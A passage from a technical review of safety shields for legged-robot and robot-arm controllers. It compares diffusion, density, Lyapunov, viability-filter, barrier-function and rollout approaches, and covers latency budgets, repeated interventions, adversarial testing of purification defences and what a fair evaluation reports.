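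Diffusion is no longer always too slow for a 50 Hz controller, but projection is still far faster. CMP took 2.99 ms per step on the real robot, compared with 2.97 ms for UMI-on-Legs. Cheng and colleagues believe that even the extra 1–2.4 ms needed by the other shields hurt their hardware results. They did not test this separately, but if they are right, a sampler that finishes just within 20 ms could still make the robot less stable.

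In return, a diffusion shield could work with a controller that is already trained. Both CMP and the *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* filter rely on an encoder trained together with the controller, so engineers can't easily add them to an existing robot. They also can't assume that distance from the origin indicates danger in another controller's latent space. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) uses a humanoid controller whose latent commands all have length 16, so distance can't distinguish safe commands from dangerous ones. The study searches these commands for behaviours the controller wasn't trained to perform, such as lifting a shutter and passing beneath it.

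Diffusion can also represent separate groups of safe commands without fixing their number in advance, and it can generate several replacement commands for the shield to compare. Its output is an ordinary command that an operator can read, whereas CMP's correction is six latent numbers. Designers training a new controller could combine the approaches by projecting first and sampling from the diffusion model only if a separate safety estimator rejects the result. The two CMP failures in which the corrected command was still unsafe would be natural test cases for this.

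## Why a familiar command is not always a safe one

A shield that relies on a density model passes a command because it resembles commands that worked before. This inference from "probable under the model" to "safe" depends on four assumptions:

- The model gives high probability only to commands that were common in its training data.
- The controller can reliably carry out the commands in that data.
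- A command that causes no failure now leaves the robot in a state from which it can continue safely.
- Nothing that affects safety has changed since engineers collected the data.

Any of these can be false while the other three are true.

### Lucky successes and imperfect models

Removing failed trials still leaves some commands in the training data that the controller has not mastered. Random disturbances also blur the edge of the feasible set. Ioannidis, Reda and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters*, illustrate this with numbers drawn evenly between −2 and 2. They count those between −1 and 1 as successes and train a diffusion model on them. If random noise shifts each number just before the test, some numbers outside the limits pass. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, about 4% of the recorded successes would be outside the limits, and a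 perfect model of the data would generate them at the same rate. Similarly, a patch of unusually good grip could let a walking robot pass a trial it would normally fail.

Even without this noise, when all the training data were inside the limits, some of the model's samples fell outside them. The learned density falls off more gradually than the data, which stop abruptly at −1 and 1.

In *PolyFlow*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error in a simulated maze. They recorded 1,000 paths from one corner to the opposite one, then narrowed the corridors by 0.4 m, so some of the recorded paths ran into the walls. A flow-matching model trained on all the paths generated safe ones 84.5% of the time. A new model trained only on the paths that were still safe did so 96.5% of the time. A third model, which had the walls built into its calculations, reached 100%.

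Filtering the data therefore eliminated more than three quarters of the violations. To find out why the rest remained, the team trained a model on the safe paths for 100 times as long and generated paths with a more accurate solver. With 100, 200 or 500 solver steps, 94.5% of the paths were safe. Since going beyond 100 steps made no difference, the remaining errors probably came from the network itself. With only ten steps, 75.5% of the paths were safe. Taking small steps for the first nine tenths of the process and then one large step gave 79%, because a large step near a wall can overshoot it. Designers of a shield that has only 20 milliseconds per check may be tempted to use large steps too.

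The experiment shows that a model trained only on safe examples can generate unsafe ones, which supports checking replacement commands before sending them, as in the loop described earlier. Its percentages don't translate directly into error rates for commands, because each path has 300 points and is unsafe if any of them is inside a wall, whereas a command might have only three numbers.

### What built-in constraints guarantee

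PolyFlow keeps every sample inside a region with flat sides, described by a list of linear inequalities. Sampling starts from a random point *x* in the region. At each step, the network proposes a direction, and the program calculates the point *z* where a ray in that direction would hit the boundary. It then moves the sample part of the way there:

*x*_next = *x* + *γ*(*z* − *x*)

The network also sets *γ*, which is always between 0 and 1, so the sample can't cross the boundary even if the network is badly trained.

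This works only if the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside. The region allowed by the friction limit on running and turning is not convex. If speed times turning rate can be at most 9.8 m/s², a robot can run at 2 m/s while turning at 4.9 rad/s, or at 3.5 m/s while turning at 2.8 rad/s. Halfway between these commands, at 2.75 m/s and 3.85 rad/s, the product is 10.6 m/s², over the limit. Engineers would have to cover the feasible region with several convex pieces, as Ma and colleagues did by dividing the maze into rectangles.

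The guarantee also covers only the generated numbers, not what the robot does with them. In one test, Ma and colleagues limited the predicted height and vertical speed of a simulated hopping robot. Every generated plan satisfied the limits, but when the robot carried out the plans, it broke the limits in up to 33% of time steps, compared with 35% for an unconstrained model. Its largest violation was less than a third as big as the unconstrained model's. In another test, which limited the actions themselves, there were no violations during execution. A command shield can likewise enforce an exact limit on commands, but whether the robot falls depends on its state, which the shield controls only indirectly.

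### Probable steps that lead out of the data

A density model scores each command separately, without accounting for where the command leads. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor, and the training data contain 400 commands. From the middle, the robot went left and right equally often. At the left end it always stood still, but at the right end it received 50 different commands, once each.

| Position | Command | Times recorded | Density | Worst density ahead |
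|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 m left | 50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| −1 m and −2 m | 1 m left | 50 each | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| −3 m | stay | 50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0 m | 1 m right | 50 | 0.125 | 0.0025 |
| +1 m and +2 m | 1 m right | 50 each | 0.125 | 0.0025 |
| +3 m | stay | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| +3 m | 49 longer moves to the right | 1 each | 0.0025 | 0 |

A shield that requires a density of at least 0.1 allows all three moves to the right. The robot then reaches +3 m, where there is almost no data and the shield blocks every command. The shield would also have blocked turning back at +1 m, because the robot never did so in the recordings. Checking three commands ahead wouldn't help, since all three are common.

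The example adapts a construction from *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022). The paper proves that for any fixed planning horizon, there is a dataset on which a density threshold fails in this way, even if the planner has perfect models of the data and the robot's motion.

Their remedy is to score each command by the worst density ahead (last column), which is the lowest density the robot will encounter if it chooses all its later commands as well as possible. Moving right from the middle now scores 0.0025, so the shield rejects it and the robot can only go left.

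### Lyapunov density models

In control theory, a Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, similar to an energy, that a controller can always keep from rising. If the number is lowest at a resting point, the controller can keep the system near that point. Kang and colleagues replace the resting point with a dataset.

Write *P*(*s*, *c*) for the density of state *s* and command *c* together in the training data, and *s*′ for the state that the command leads to. (Kang and colleagues consider low-level actions, but the mathematics is the same for commands if the system is the robot together with its controller.) A function *G* is a Lyapunov density model if it is continuous and meets two conditions for every *s* and *c*:

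- *G*(*s*, *c*) ≥ −log *P*(*s*, *c*)
- some next command *c*′ has *G*(*s*′, *c*′) ≤ *G*(*s*, *c*)

Suppose a command has *G* ≤ −log *d*, where *d* is the lowest density the designers will accept. The first condition guarantees that its density is at least *d*. The second guarantees a next command whose *G* is no higher, so that command's density is also at least *d*, and the same argument applies at every later step. The robot can stay at density *d* or above forever, provided the shield keeps choosing commands with *G* ≤ −log *d*.

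The least restrictive function of this kind is the negative logarithm of the worst density ahead. To compute it, a program starts with *G* = −log *P* and repeatedly applies

*G*(*s*, *c*) ← max{ −log *P*(*s*, *c*), min over *c*′ of *G*(*s*′, *c*′) }

In the corridor, the first round lowers the score to 0.0025 for the move that starts at +2 m. The second round does the same for the move that starts at +1 m, and the third for the move that starts at the middle, where the robot still has a choice.

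A shield's diffusion model, as described so far, could not supply *P*, because it models the density of a command given the state. At +1 m, moving right has a conditional probability of 1 because it is the only command recorded there. The same would be true of the single command recorded at a position the robot had reached only once. Because the model does not measure how rare a state is, the designers would need a joint model of states and commands.

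The guarantee also concerns familiarity rather than safety. Suppose the robot at −3 m was slowly sliding off a ledge and always fell just after the trial ended. The data would then include many trials in which standing still there counted as a success, and the Lyapunov density model would send the robot to that ledge.

### When the density guarantee holds

The exact guarantee assumes that the same command in the same state always has the same result, and that both *P* and *G* are correct. Kang and colleagues also derive a weaker guarantee for a learned *G*. This guarantee depends on the errors in the two learned models, how much the density can rise along a path, and a discount factor. The discount factor is a number of at most 1 that reduces the weight of distant steps and makes the learning easier to analyse.

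Discounting weakens the guarantee quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no learning errors, a command that passes at a density of 0.1 guarantees a density of only about 0.002 after 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 commands a second. After ten seconds, the guaranteed density is practically zero. Without discounting, the bound does not decay this way, but it requires the system to settle into states where the ordinary density and the worst density ahead are nearly equal.

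How much the method adds depends on the controller that produced the data. Kang and colleagues compared two datasets from a simple system that spirals outwards unless something corrects it. In the first, the actions were random and mostly small, so small actions were common everywhere, but the system could remain at high density only in a tiny region near the centre. The second came from a noisy controller that pulled the system back, and in that dataset the system could remain in most of the high-density region. Recordings of a competent walking controller under ordinary commands are probably more like the second dataset, so an ordinary density threshold might work fairly well until someone sends an unusual sequence of familiar commands.

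### The experiments

Kang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient who needs insulin. In each task, a planner used a learned model of the system to choose the action with the best predicted result, subject to a constraint. The team compared constraints based on the Lyapunov density model, an ordinary density model and disagreement among five learned models of the system, and also ran the planner without a constraint. With each constraint set to its best threshold, the Lyapunov density model gave the highest reward in all three tasks, while the unconstrained planner rarely succeeded.

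The threshold still mattered a great deal. The hopper fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to its target with a medium one, and stood still with a strict one. Standing still kept the robot upright and within its training data, but it did not complete the task.

These results support looking beyond the next step, but they are weaker evidence about density on its own. For the hopper and the lander, the team manually assigned a low density to points where a run had ended early. This gave the Lyapunov density model information about failures that the ordinary density model apparently did not receive. The planner also looked only one step ahead in every task. Longer planning might have reduced the difference between the methods in these tasks, although the proof shows that it can fail in specially constructed cases.

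When none of the planner's sampled actions passed the constraint, the system used a second network trained to find actions with the lowest *G*. A shield could use such a network in its fallback to bring the robot back towards familiar states instead of stopping it abruptly.

### Hidden obstacles and harmless surprises

A density model gives the same score whenever its inputs are the same. If a robot's density model receives only joint readings and the command, placing a hurdle in front of the robot doesn't change the probability the model assigns to walking forward at 1 m/s. A better density model with the same inputs would have the same problem.

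Ioannidis and colleagues built this situation into two of their tests. A simulated humanoid had to step over hurdles 25 to 35 cm high and walk around cylinders with a radius of 0.5 to 1.5 m, but its diffusion planner received no information about either. The hurdles were low enough to clear with an ordinary walking motion, so whether the robot tripped depended on exactly where it stepped.

Unfamiliar commands can also be safe, like the request for 1.1 m/s in the first section. Rejecting them is risky, because a robot that stands still whenever a command is unusual cannot step away from an unusual danger.

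### Learned viability filters

These problems call for a separate test that measures safety directly. The system by Ioannidis and colleagues is close to a command shield because it chooses footsteps for a finished walking controller without changing it. A diffusion model receives the robot's state, a height map of the ground and a target to walk towards, then proposes plans of four footsteps with three coordinates each. A second network, the viability filter, scores every plan, and the system sends the best one to the controller. It plans again after each footstep.

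The team collected the training data by having the controller follow random footsteps and labelling each group of four a success or a failure. The diffusion model learns only from the successes, while the filter learns from both. The filter can also receive information that the planner lacks, such as the position of a hurdle. Several filters can score the same plans, so engineers can add one for cylinders without retraining the rest of the system.

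The filter estimates a plan's expected sum of rewards. The robot earns 1 for every step on which it has not failed, and a discount factor *γ* (not the *γ* in PolyFlow) reduces the value of later steps. A plan that lets the robot continue forever without failing therefore gets the maximum score, 1/(1 − *γ*). The paper suggests that a system could accept any plan that scores at least 95% of this maximum.

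This score combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would happen. If *γ* is 0.9, a plan certain to cause a fall after ten steps scores 65% of the maximum, so the filter rejects it. A plan certain to cause a fall after 29 steps scores just over 95% and passes. A plan with a 4% chance of an immediate fall and no later risk also passes. Frequent replanning helps with the distant fall if the robot can still avoid it later, but it doesn't reduce the immediate risk, and a 4% chance of falling at every step would be far too high.

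Ioannidis and colleagues report that the filters worked for climbing platforms, stepping over hurdles and avoiding obstacles, and that they were much faster than steering the diffusion model during sampling. The filters have no formal guarantee because they are learned estimates that can be wrong. They need no model of the robot's motion at runtime, but training them requires examples of failures, which in practice means using a simulator. *CMP*'s safety estimator has the same requirement.

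The filter can only choose among the plans it receives. If 5% of the planner's samples clear a hurdle that the planner has no information about, a batch of 50 will contain no plan that clears it about 8% of the time. Then even the highest-scoring plan may lead to a fall, so a shield should require a minimum score and use its fallback when no plan reaches that score.

The diffusion model is still useful here because it proposes plans like those the filter was trained on. A search over all possible footsteps would probably find some strange plan that the filter wrongly rated as excellent. A plan's high density is better evidence that its safety estimate is reliable than that the plan is safe.

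### Filters that treat uncertainty as a danger

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that combines a safety test with a check on the test's reliability. The filter uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts how each action will change it. A classifier gives each latent state a safety margin, which is negative for visible failures such as a spill. The filter uses reachability analysis, described in the first section, to estimate whether the robot can still avoid failure after a proposed action. If it can't, a fallback policy takes over.

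A world model can make an unfamiliar danger look safe. In one example, a simulated car has to avoid two areas, but the training data contain no runs in which it enters one of them. The model wrongly predicts that a car driving into that area would jump to a safe place outside it. The predicted state looks ordinary, so a detector that examined only that state would not flag it.

Seo and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty about the transition from one state to the next. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree, taking into account how uncertain each prediction is. For example, suppose two networks predict positions 20 cm apart. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the disagreement score is 0.38. If each has a standard deviation of 1 m, the score is only 0.005, because the two predicted distributions largely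 overlap. The measure is meant to detect missing knowledge rather than ordinary randomness.

The filter treats any transition with a disagreement score above a threshold as a failure, like a spill or a collision. The reachability calculation rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to avoid a known failure or an unreliable prediction. A Lyapunov density model also takes account of where an action leads, but this filter includes failures the classifier has learned to recognise, so a familiar but dangerous state doesn't count as safe.

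The threshold is set by conformal prediction on held-out transitions, which guarantees that at least a chosen share of transitions like those in the data will count as familiar. As with the alarm thresholds earlier, this limits false alarms but not missed dangers. The fallback policy can also fail if the world model or the learned value function is inaccurate.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on a real robot arm, including a game of Jenga in which a person controlled the arm remotely. They report that it prevented failures even when the training data had limited coverage. They designed it to treat unfamiliar outcomes as potentially unsafe, so it will also reject some harmless actions. This is reasonable for an arm that can pause beside a tower of blocks, but when a legged robot is in the middle of a jump, the filter may have only unfamiliar actions to choose from.

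### Barrier functions inside the sampler

If engineers can write safety as a formula, they can enforce it while the model generates a sample. SafeDiffuser (Xiao et al., 2023) does this with control barrier functions in a diffusion model. Safe flow matching (Dai et al., 2025) and SafeFlowMatcher (2025) apply barrier functions to flow-matching models.

Suppose *h* = 9.8 − *vω*, which is positive when a command satisfies the friction limit. A half-finished sample has a speed of 3 m/s and a turning rate of 2 rad/s, so *h* = 3.8. The network's next step would raise the turning rate to 4 rad/s, making *h* = −2.2. A barrier condition might require *h* to keep at least half its value from one sampling step to the next. A correction that changes only the turning rate would then lower it from 4 to 2.63 rad/s, where *h* = 1.9. Under this condition, later steps can approach the friction limit but not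 cross it.

Like *CS-Pi*, these methods need a formula for the constraint. If the barrier function is valid and the correction can be solved at every sampling step, the finished sample satisfies the formula. These sampling steps do not correspond to moments in the robot's movement. A command that satisfies the friction formula could still make the robot fall for another reason.

With many constraints, a single correction may not be able to satisfy them all. Ma and colleagues tested SafeDiffuser's three variants (robust, relaxed and time-varying) and safe flow matching in their maze, representing the walls as smooth, rounded shapes. They allowed small violations when the constraints conflicted, which removed the theoretical guarantee. By default, the diffusion samplers took 256 steps and the flow-matching samplers took 200, while PolyFlow always took ten. The table gives the share of safe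 paths.

| Sampler | Default steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow matching | 76.5% | 84.5% |
| Safe flow matching | 96.5% | 53.0% |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 34.0% | 14.5% |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 94.5% | 0% |
| PolyFlow | 100% | 100% |

This comparison comes from the PolyFlow paper, and the maze suited a method that could divide its corridors into rectangles. On the simpler tests with the hopping and walking robots, safe flow matching and the robust SafeDiffuser generated only safe plans. Barrier corrections also take time. In the maze, safe flow matching needed 153.5 seconds for a batch of 200 paths, compared with 3.65 seconds for ordinary flow matching with the same number of steps. Correcting a command with three numbers and one constraint would take much less computation.

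### Shielded rollouts

A shield can also test a command before sending it. In a shielded rollout, the shield simulates the command for a short time and then the fallback. It accepts the command only if the robot stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe, such as standing still.

Suppose a robot runs at 3 m/s towards a wall 2 m away, can brake at 3 m/s², and checks its command every tenth of a second. Braking takes 1.5 m. Continuing for another tenth of a second and then braking takes 1.8 m, so the shield allows it. At the next check, the wall is 1.7 m away, so the shield rejects the same command. The robot can still stop, because the shield confirmed this before allowing the previous command. A density model without information about the wall would give 3 m/s the same score at both checks.

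If the simulation is accurate and the starting state is correct, this method keeps the robot safe indefinitely, no matter where the commands come from. It needs a model of the robot and its surroundings, a definition of failure, and a fallback that works, but no density model. A diffusion model could still propose the replacement commands that the shield simulates.

A simulator that tests each command for a legged robot by simulating one second of movement must run 50 times faster than real time to meet a 20-millisecond limit. The high-fidelity simulator that Li and colleagues used for Cassie ran about ten times slower than real time, which is about 500 times too slow. A simplified model could meet the limit, but the guarantee would then apply to the simplified robot, and engineers would need to add a safety margin for the difference between it and the real one.

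## Speed, repeated intervention and deliberate manipulation

A shield for a 50 Hz controller must finish each check within 20 ms, and the rest of the system uses some of that time. In *Mind the Phase* (2026), a small network on a desktop computer controlled a quadruped over a cable, with an end-to-end delay of 2–5 ms. That would leave a similar robot about 15 ms for its shield.

### Counting passes through the network

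Suppose the shield scores each command from 30 noisy copies, ten at each of three noise levels, and its sampler takes ten denoising steps. If the request passes, the shield evaluates the network 30 times. In the worst case, the replacement loop described earlier fails at all three of its noise levels. Denoising the 30 candidates then takes 300 network evaluations, scoring them takes 900, and scoring the request and the last accepted command takes 60, for a total of 1,260.

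The delay depends mainly on how many evaluations must run one after another. A graphics chip can process all the copies of a command as one batch, but each denoising step needs the result of the previous one. If a batch counts as one pass, the worst case takes 35 passes in sequence, with eleven at each noise level and one each for the request and the last accepted command. A shield that scores those two commands together and denoises all the candidates in parallel needs 12 passes, or four with a two-step sampler.

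DiffuseLoco, the diffusion controller by Huang and colleagues, gives a rough idea of the time per pass. It makes ten passes through a 6.8-million-parameter network for each action. Compiling the network for a mobile graphics chip raised the rate from 17 to 116.5 actions per second, or about 0.86 ms per pass. At that speed, 35 passes take 30 ms and 12 take about 10 ms, so only the parallel version is fast enough. This estimate assumes that a batch takes no longer than a single evaluation, which is doubtful for a batch of 900. The shield could save time by scoring only the few candidates nearest the request.

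Sampling only after an alarm keeps average computation near one pass per check. It doesn't reduce the worst case, which occurs when the robot most needs a replacement, so designers still have to allow for it.

### Measured times

These delays vary across recent robot systems. *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) and *PredActor* control humanoids. *Equivariant Visual-Tactile Diffusion Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), *RTPolicy* (2026) and *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) describe manipulation controllers that use camera images. *TOP* (2025) runs a VAE encoder and two small controllers on a humanoid, without diffusion.

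| System | Hardware | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TOP* | onboard computer | encoder and both controllers | 4.9 ms |
| DiffuseLoco, 10 steps | mobile graphics chip | sampling | 8.6 ms |
| *Generate, Track, Improve* | Jetson Thor | trajectory generation | 11 ms |
| *PredActor*, 2 steps | Jetson Orin NX | complete control step | 16.8 ms (median) |
| *Equivariant Visual-Tactile Diffusion Policy*, 8 steps | RTX 3090 | network only | 61–80 ms |
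| *RTPolicy* | Jetson Orin NX | camera image to actions | 143 ms |
| *From Pixels to Actions*, 2 steps | RTX 3090 | request to actions | 154 ms |
| *From Pixels to Actions*, 10 steps | RTX 3090 | request to actions | 262 ms |

The slowest systems in the table all process images. In *From Pixels to Actions*, reducing the number of sampling steps from ten to two cut sampling time from 163 to 32 ms, but total delay fell by only 41%, partly because the main image and language network took 85 ms either way. A command shield without camera input avoids most of that fixed delay.

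Comparisons between diffusion and single-pass controllers need similar care. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) reports 17.5 ms for its own single-pass controller and 382 ms for a diffusion-based one on the same data-centre chip. The controllers have different designs, so diffusion may not explain the whole difference.

A median response time also doesn't show how often answers are late. *PredActor* met the 20 ms limit in 593 of 600 control steps, but at 50 Hz the other seven average one late answer every 1.7 seconds. A shield needs a rule for late answers, such as repeating the last accepted command once and switching to the fallback if the next answer is late too.

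### Commands and motor targets change at different rates

The operator in *Mind the Phase* typed speed commands in steps of 0.5 m/s, while the controller computed about 55 actions a second. *Generate, Track, Improve* separates slow and fast computation further. Its flow-matching model produces a new trajectory every 0.24 seconds, and a small network that runs in less than 1 ms follows it. A shield could likewise score commands at 50 Hz, prepare possible replacements more slowly in the background, and score those replacements again before using them.

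The shield must recheck a command even when the command hasn't changed, because a constant command can become infeasible when the robot's state changes. At 3 m/s, a robot moves 6 cm between checks at 50 Hz but 72 cm in 0.24 seconds.

DiffuseLoco trained its network on sensor readings that were one step old, so the computer can calculate the next action while the robot carries out the current one. A shield could do the same, as long as its designers trained and calibrated it with that delay.

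### Fewer denoising steps

A sampler can save time by removing more noise in each step, but larger steps make its output less accurate. In the speed example, a deterministic sampler that goes from pure noise to a command in one step always returns the mean. With two steps and an intermediate stop at ᾱ = 0.5, its samples have a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. This error only makes the replacements more cautious.

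The same error is dangerous in the example of the hole, where the one-step sampler always returns the step into it and the two-step sampler puts 42% of its samples between −0.5 and +0.5. These figures assume an ideal denoiser and an ordinary sampler. A network trained to jump to the end of the many-step path, like the one in FlashBack, can avoid the problem. With an ordinary few-step sampler, scoring the candidates before sending one becomes essential.

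Huang and colleagues compared their sampler with two versions of a faster deterministic one on a real quadruped. At a commanded speed of 0.5 m/s, the average speed error was 13% with their sampler and 41% and 38% with the others. In 25 runs with each sampler, the robot never fell with theirs, but it fell twice with one of the alternatives and once with the other. However, *PredActor* reports that two steps gave a good balance between speed and recovery from disturbances. The number of steps therefore needs testing on the robot itself.

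### When the shield intervenes repeatedly

Each replacement command changes the state in which the shield makes its next decision. A series of replacements can lead the robot into states that neither the controller nor the shield encountered in training. The robot may then walk less reliably, and the shield's estimate of what is feasible may become less accurate, which can cause further mistaken interventions.

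Independent sampling can also make the shield switch back and forth between conflicting commands. Suppose an operator steers a robot towards a post, and the feasible commands take the robot past it on the left or the right. If the shield draws a new replacement command at each check, with equal odds for the two sides, it changes sides about 25 times a second. The robot can't respond that quickly, so it roughly follows the average of the commands and walks into the post.

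The shield can avoid this by keeping its last replacement as long as it still passes the check, or by choosing the candidate nearest to the last command it sent. Its designers could also give the network a history of recent commands. DiffuseLoco uses one, and its robot kept one gait under a steady command, changing from a trot to a pace only after a sudden stop.

### Braking along the intended path

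A filter can also keep the robot in familiar states by changing its speed but not its path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea in PACS, a filter for diffusion-controlled robot arms. The controller generates a short sequence of arm positions, and PACS computes a smooth trajectory through them.

PACS checks up to 1,000 times a second what would happen if the arm continued briefly and then braked along the same path. It compares the space the arm could occupy with the space a nearby person could reach, allowing for sensor errors and limits on how fast people move. If these spaces overlap before the arm stops, PACS carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. For tasks that involve touching a person, it instead limits the energy of the contact, for example to 0.001 joules for a fork near the face.

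The controller receives camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so a slower arm does not look unfamiliar to it.

In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, average success was 69% with PACS and 4% with a control barrier function, which pushes the arm away from danger. Following the same trajectories without braking gave 70%, so braking lowered success by only about one percentage point.

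When a real arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the workspace, it succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with the barrier function. Without a filter, it completed 77% of runs but violated the safety limits in every run. A safety check took 0.20 ms on average with PACS and 0.64 ms with the barrier function, but PACS needed another 5 ms whenever it recalculated the trajectory.

These results are strong evidence that how a filter intervenes affects whether a learned controller can finish its task. But the team compared its own method with only one barrier filter, and the tasks suited braking because the person eventually moved away. An arm that brakes for a fixed obstacle may wait forever. A legged robot cannot freeze mid-stride, and its controller usually needs velocity readings to balance.

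The nearest equivalent for walking commands is to reduce forward speed and turning rate by the same factor, which preserves the turning radius. For the impossible request of 3.9 m/s and 5.7 rad/s, a factor of 0.66 gives about 2.6 m/s and 3.8 rad/s, which is just within the friction limit for a coefficient of 1. This takes one multiplication, and the robot stays on the intended curve if the controller follows commands accurately.

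### Training controllers to tolerate interventions

When an obstacle blocks a robot's path, the robot has to leave the path, and its controller must be able to continue from there. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language-action models for this. A robot arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct route. A barrier function kept the arm away from the obstacle.

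Each model learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 additional ones. The additional ones were more ordinary demonstrations, varied demonstrations (curved or shifted paths with no obstacle in the way) or avoidance manoeuvres. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task without a collision. Each range covers the two tasks.

| Additional demonstrations | Filter | Model π0.5 | Model GR00T N1.5 |
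|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | no | 0% | 0% |
| ordinary | yes | 5% | 40% |
| varied | yes | 65–75% | 70–75% |
| avoidance | yes | 75–90% | 75–90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but with ordinary demonstrations it also stopped π0.5 from finishing most tasks. Counting runs with collisions, the model's success rate fell from 30% to 5% with the sponge and from 45% to 5% with the drawer. Varied demonstrations recovered most of the lost performance, although none included an obstacle in the robot's way.

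The paper explains the improvement with a short proof. Let *d*₀ be the distance between the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations and the distribution the robot meets with the filter on, and let *d*₁ be the same distance for the additional demonstrations. If the additional demonstrations make up a share *β* of the data, the distance for the mixture is at most

(1 − *β*)*d*₀ + *βd*₁

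which is less than *d*₀ whenever *d*₁ is. The proof treats the states met with the filter on as fixed, though retraining the controller changes them.

The filter still reduced collisions after better training. Removing it from the retrained π0.5 models cut the share of collision-free sponge runs from 100% to 80% with varied demonstrations and to 65% with avoidance manoeuvres. With unfamiliar obstacles, the share fell to 50% and 35%, respectively.

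The equivalent for a walking robot would be to train the controller on the sudden command changes a shield makes, and to collect some of the shield's training data while the shield is active. The designers would then have to repeat the feasibility trials.

### Inputs chosen to defeat the shield

Testing a shield with random errors estimates its average failure rate but can miss rare failures that an adversary would search for. If a shield wrongly passes one in 10,000 infeasible commands, a test with 1,000 random infeasible commands would miss the problem about 90% of the time. An adversary needs to find only one such command and can then use it repeatedly. Learned adversaries have already toppled quadruped robots that passed conventional tests.

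Nobody appears to have published tests of this kind on a diffusion command shield. The closest evidence comes from purification, which uses partial noising to clean images that someone may have altered slightly, then passes them to a classifier. Researchers measure its robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly after the most damaging small changes they can find.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that earlier tests had overstated robustness because they relied on poor estimates of how a change to the image would affect the label after many denoising steps. With better estimates, robust accuracy on small photographs fell from 74% to 47% for a method called DiffPure and from 76% to 24% for another called GDMP.

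GDMP steers the cleaned image back towards the input, much as a command shield keeps its replacement close to the request. Its robust accuracy was 38% without steering, 24% when steering used squared distance, and 7% when it used a measure of visual similarity, although both kinds of steering made the classifier more accurate on unaltered images. A shield that follows the request closely may likewise preserve more of a hostile sender's influence.

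Purification also lowered the robust accuracy of one classifier from 69% to 58%. That classifier already had adversarial training, which uses altered images, so designers can't assume that a shield adds protection to a controller trained this way.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that most of the defence's apparent protection came from the testers' uncertainty about its random draws. When the testers did not know the draws, robust accuracy was 72% on small photographs and 64% on a larger image dataset. It fell to 24% and 30% when the search for damaging changes and the final test used the same draws.

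Secret random draws may still hinder a real adversary, but they are weak protection when the shield makes 50 checks a second. If an infeasible command has a 5% chance of passing each check, and the draws are independent, it has a 92% chance of passing at least once in a second. Fixed draws remove these repeated chances and make replacements more consistent, but an adversary who discovers them can predict the shield's decisions.

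*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved defence that uses more noise and keeps the result neither too close to the input nor too far from it. The method reached 44% robust accuracy on the larger image dataset and took 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 47 seconds for the previous best method. The accuracy figure comes from a standard test suite that Lee and Kim had found too weak for this kind of defence. That suite put DiffPure's robust accuracy at 64%, while their preferred test put it at 47%.

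### What carries over to commands

Liu and Wei found that the genuine part of the protection comes from compression. Diffusion models shrink changes that make an image unlike any in the training data, but largely preserve changes from one plausible image to another. Images have thousands of pixel values but far fewer ways to vary plausibly, so the model shrinks many of the possible changes.

The same calculation suggests that purification would work less well on commands. At ᾱ = 0.9, an ideal sampler preserves on average 69% of a change in a direction where feasible commands have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 2% where the standard deviation is 0.05. Purification could therefore correct a turning rate that never occurs at a given speed, but it would preserve much of a change from a slow walk to a fast one. If a command consists of three numbers that vary independently, there may be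 no direction in which purification removes nearly all of a change.

An attacker who alters an image usually has to keep the change small, but one who controls the command channel can send any command. If they sent a feasible command that walks the robot into a person, a shield that checks only feasibility would pass it.

Low dimension does help designers test the shield. For one starting state, they can compare its decisions with simulated outcomes on a dense grid of commands, like the 3,300 that Li and colleagues tested on Cassie. A *CMP* command has 24 numbers, so even ten values for each would give 10²⁴ combinations. No grid can cover all the robot's possible states either, so a targeted search remains necessary.

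### What a fair evaluation reports

No single measure is enough, because a robot that stands still rarely falls and one that ignores danger may finish more tasks. A fair evaluation of a command shield would report at least the following:

- Failures, with the number and length of the runs. Even if a robot never falls in 30 independent runs, its true failure rate could be nearly 10% at 95% confidence.
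- Needless interventions, measured by replaying flagged commands in simulation from the same states without the shield. The evaluation should also give the distance between each request and its replacement.
- Task success, both overall and without any safety violation.
- Latency on the robot's own computer, from sensor reading to checked command, including the slowest cases and the number of missed deadlines.
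- The same measures for simple baselines, including the unshielded controller, a well-chosen clamp, proportional slowing, a controlled stop after every alarm, and a controller retrained on difficult commands.
- Adaptive tests by people who know the model, the threshold and how the shield uses randomness, and who design their tests for that particular shield.
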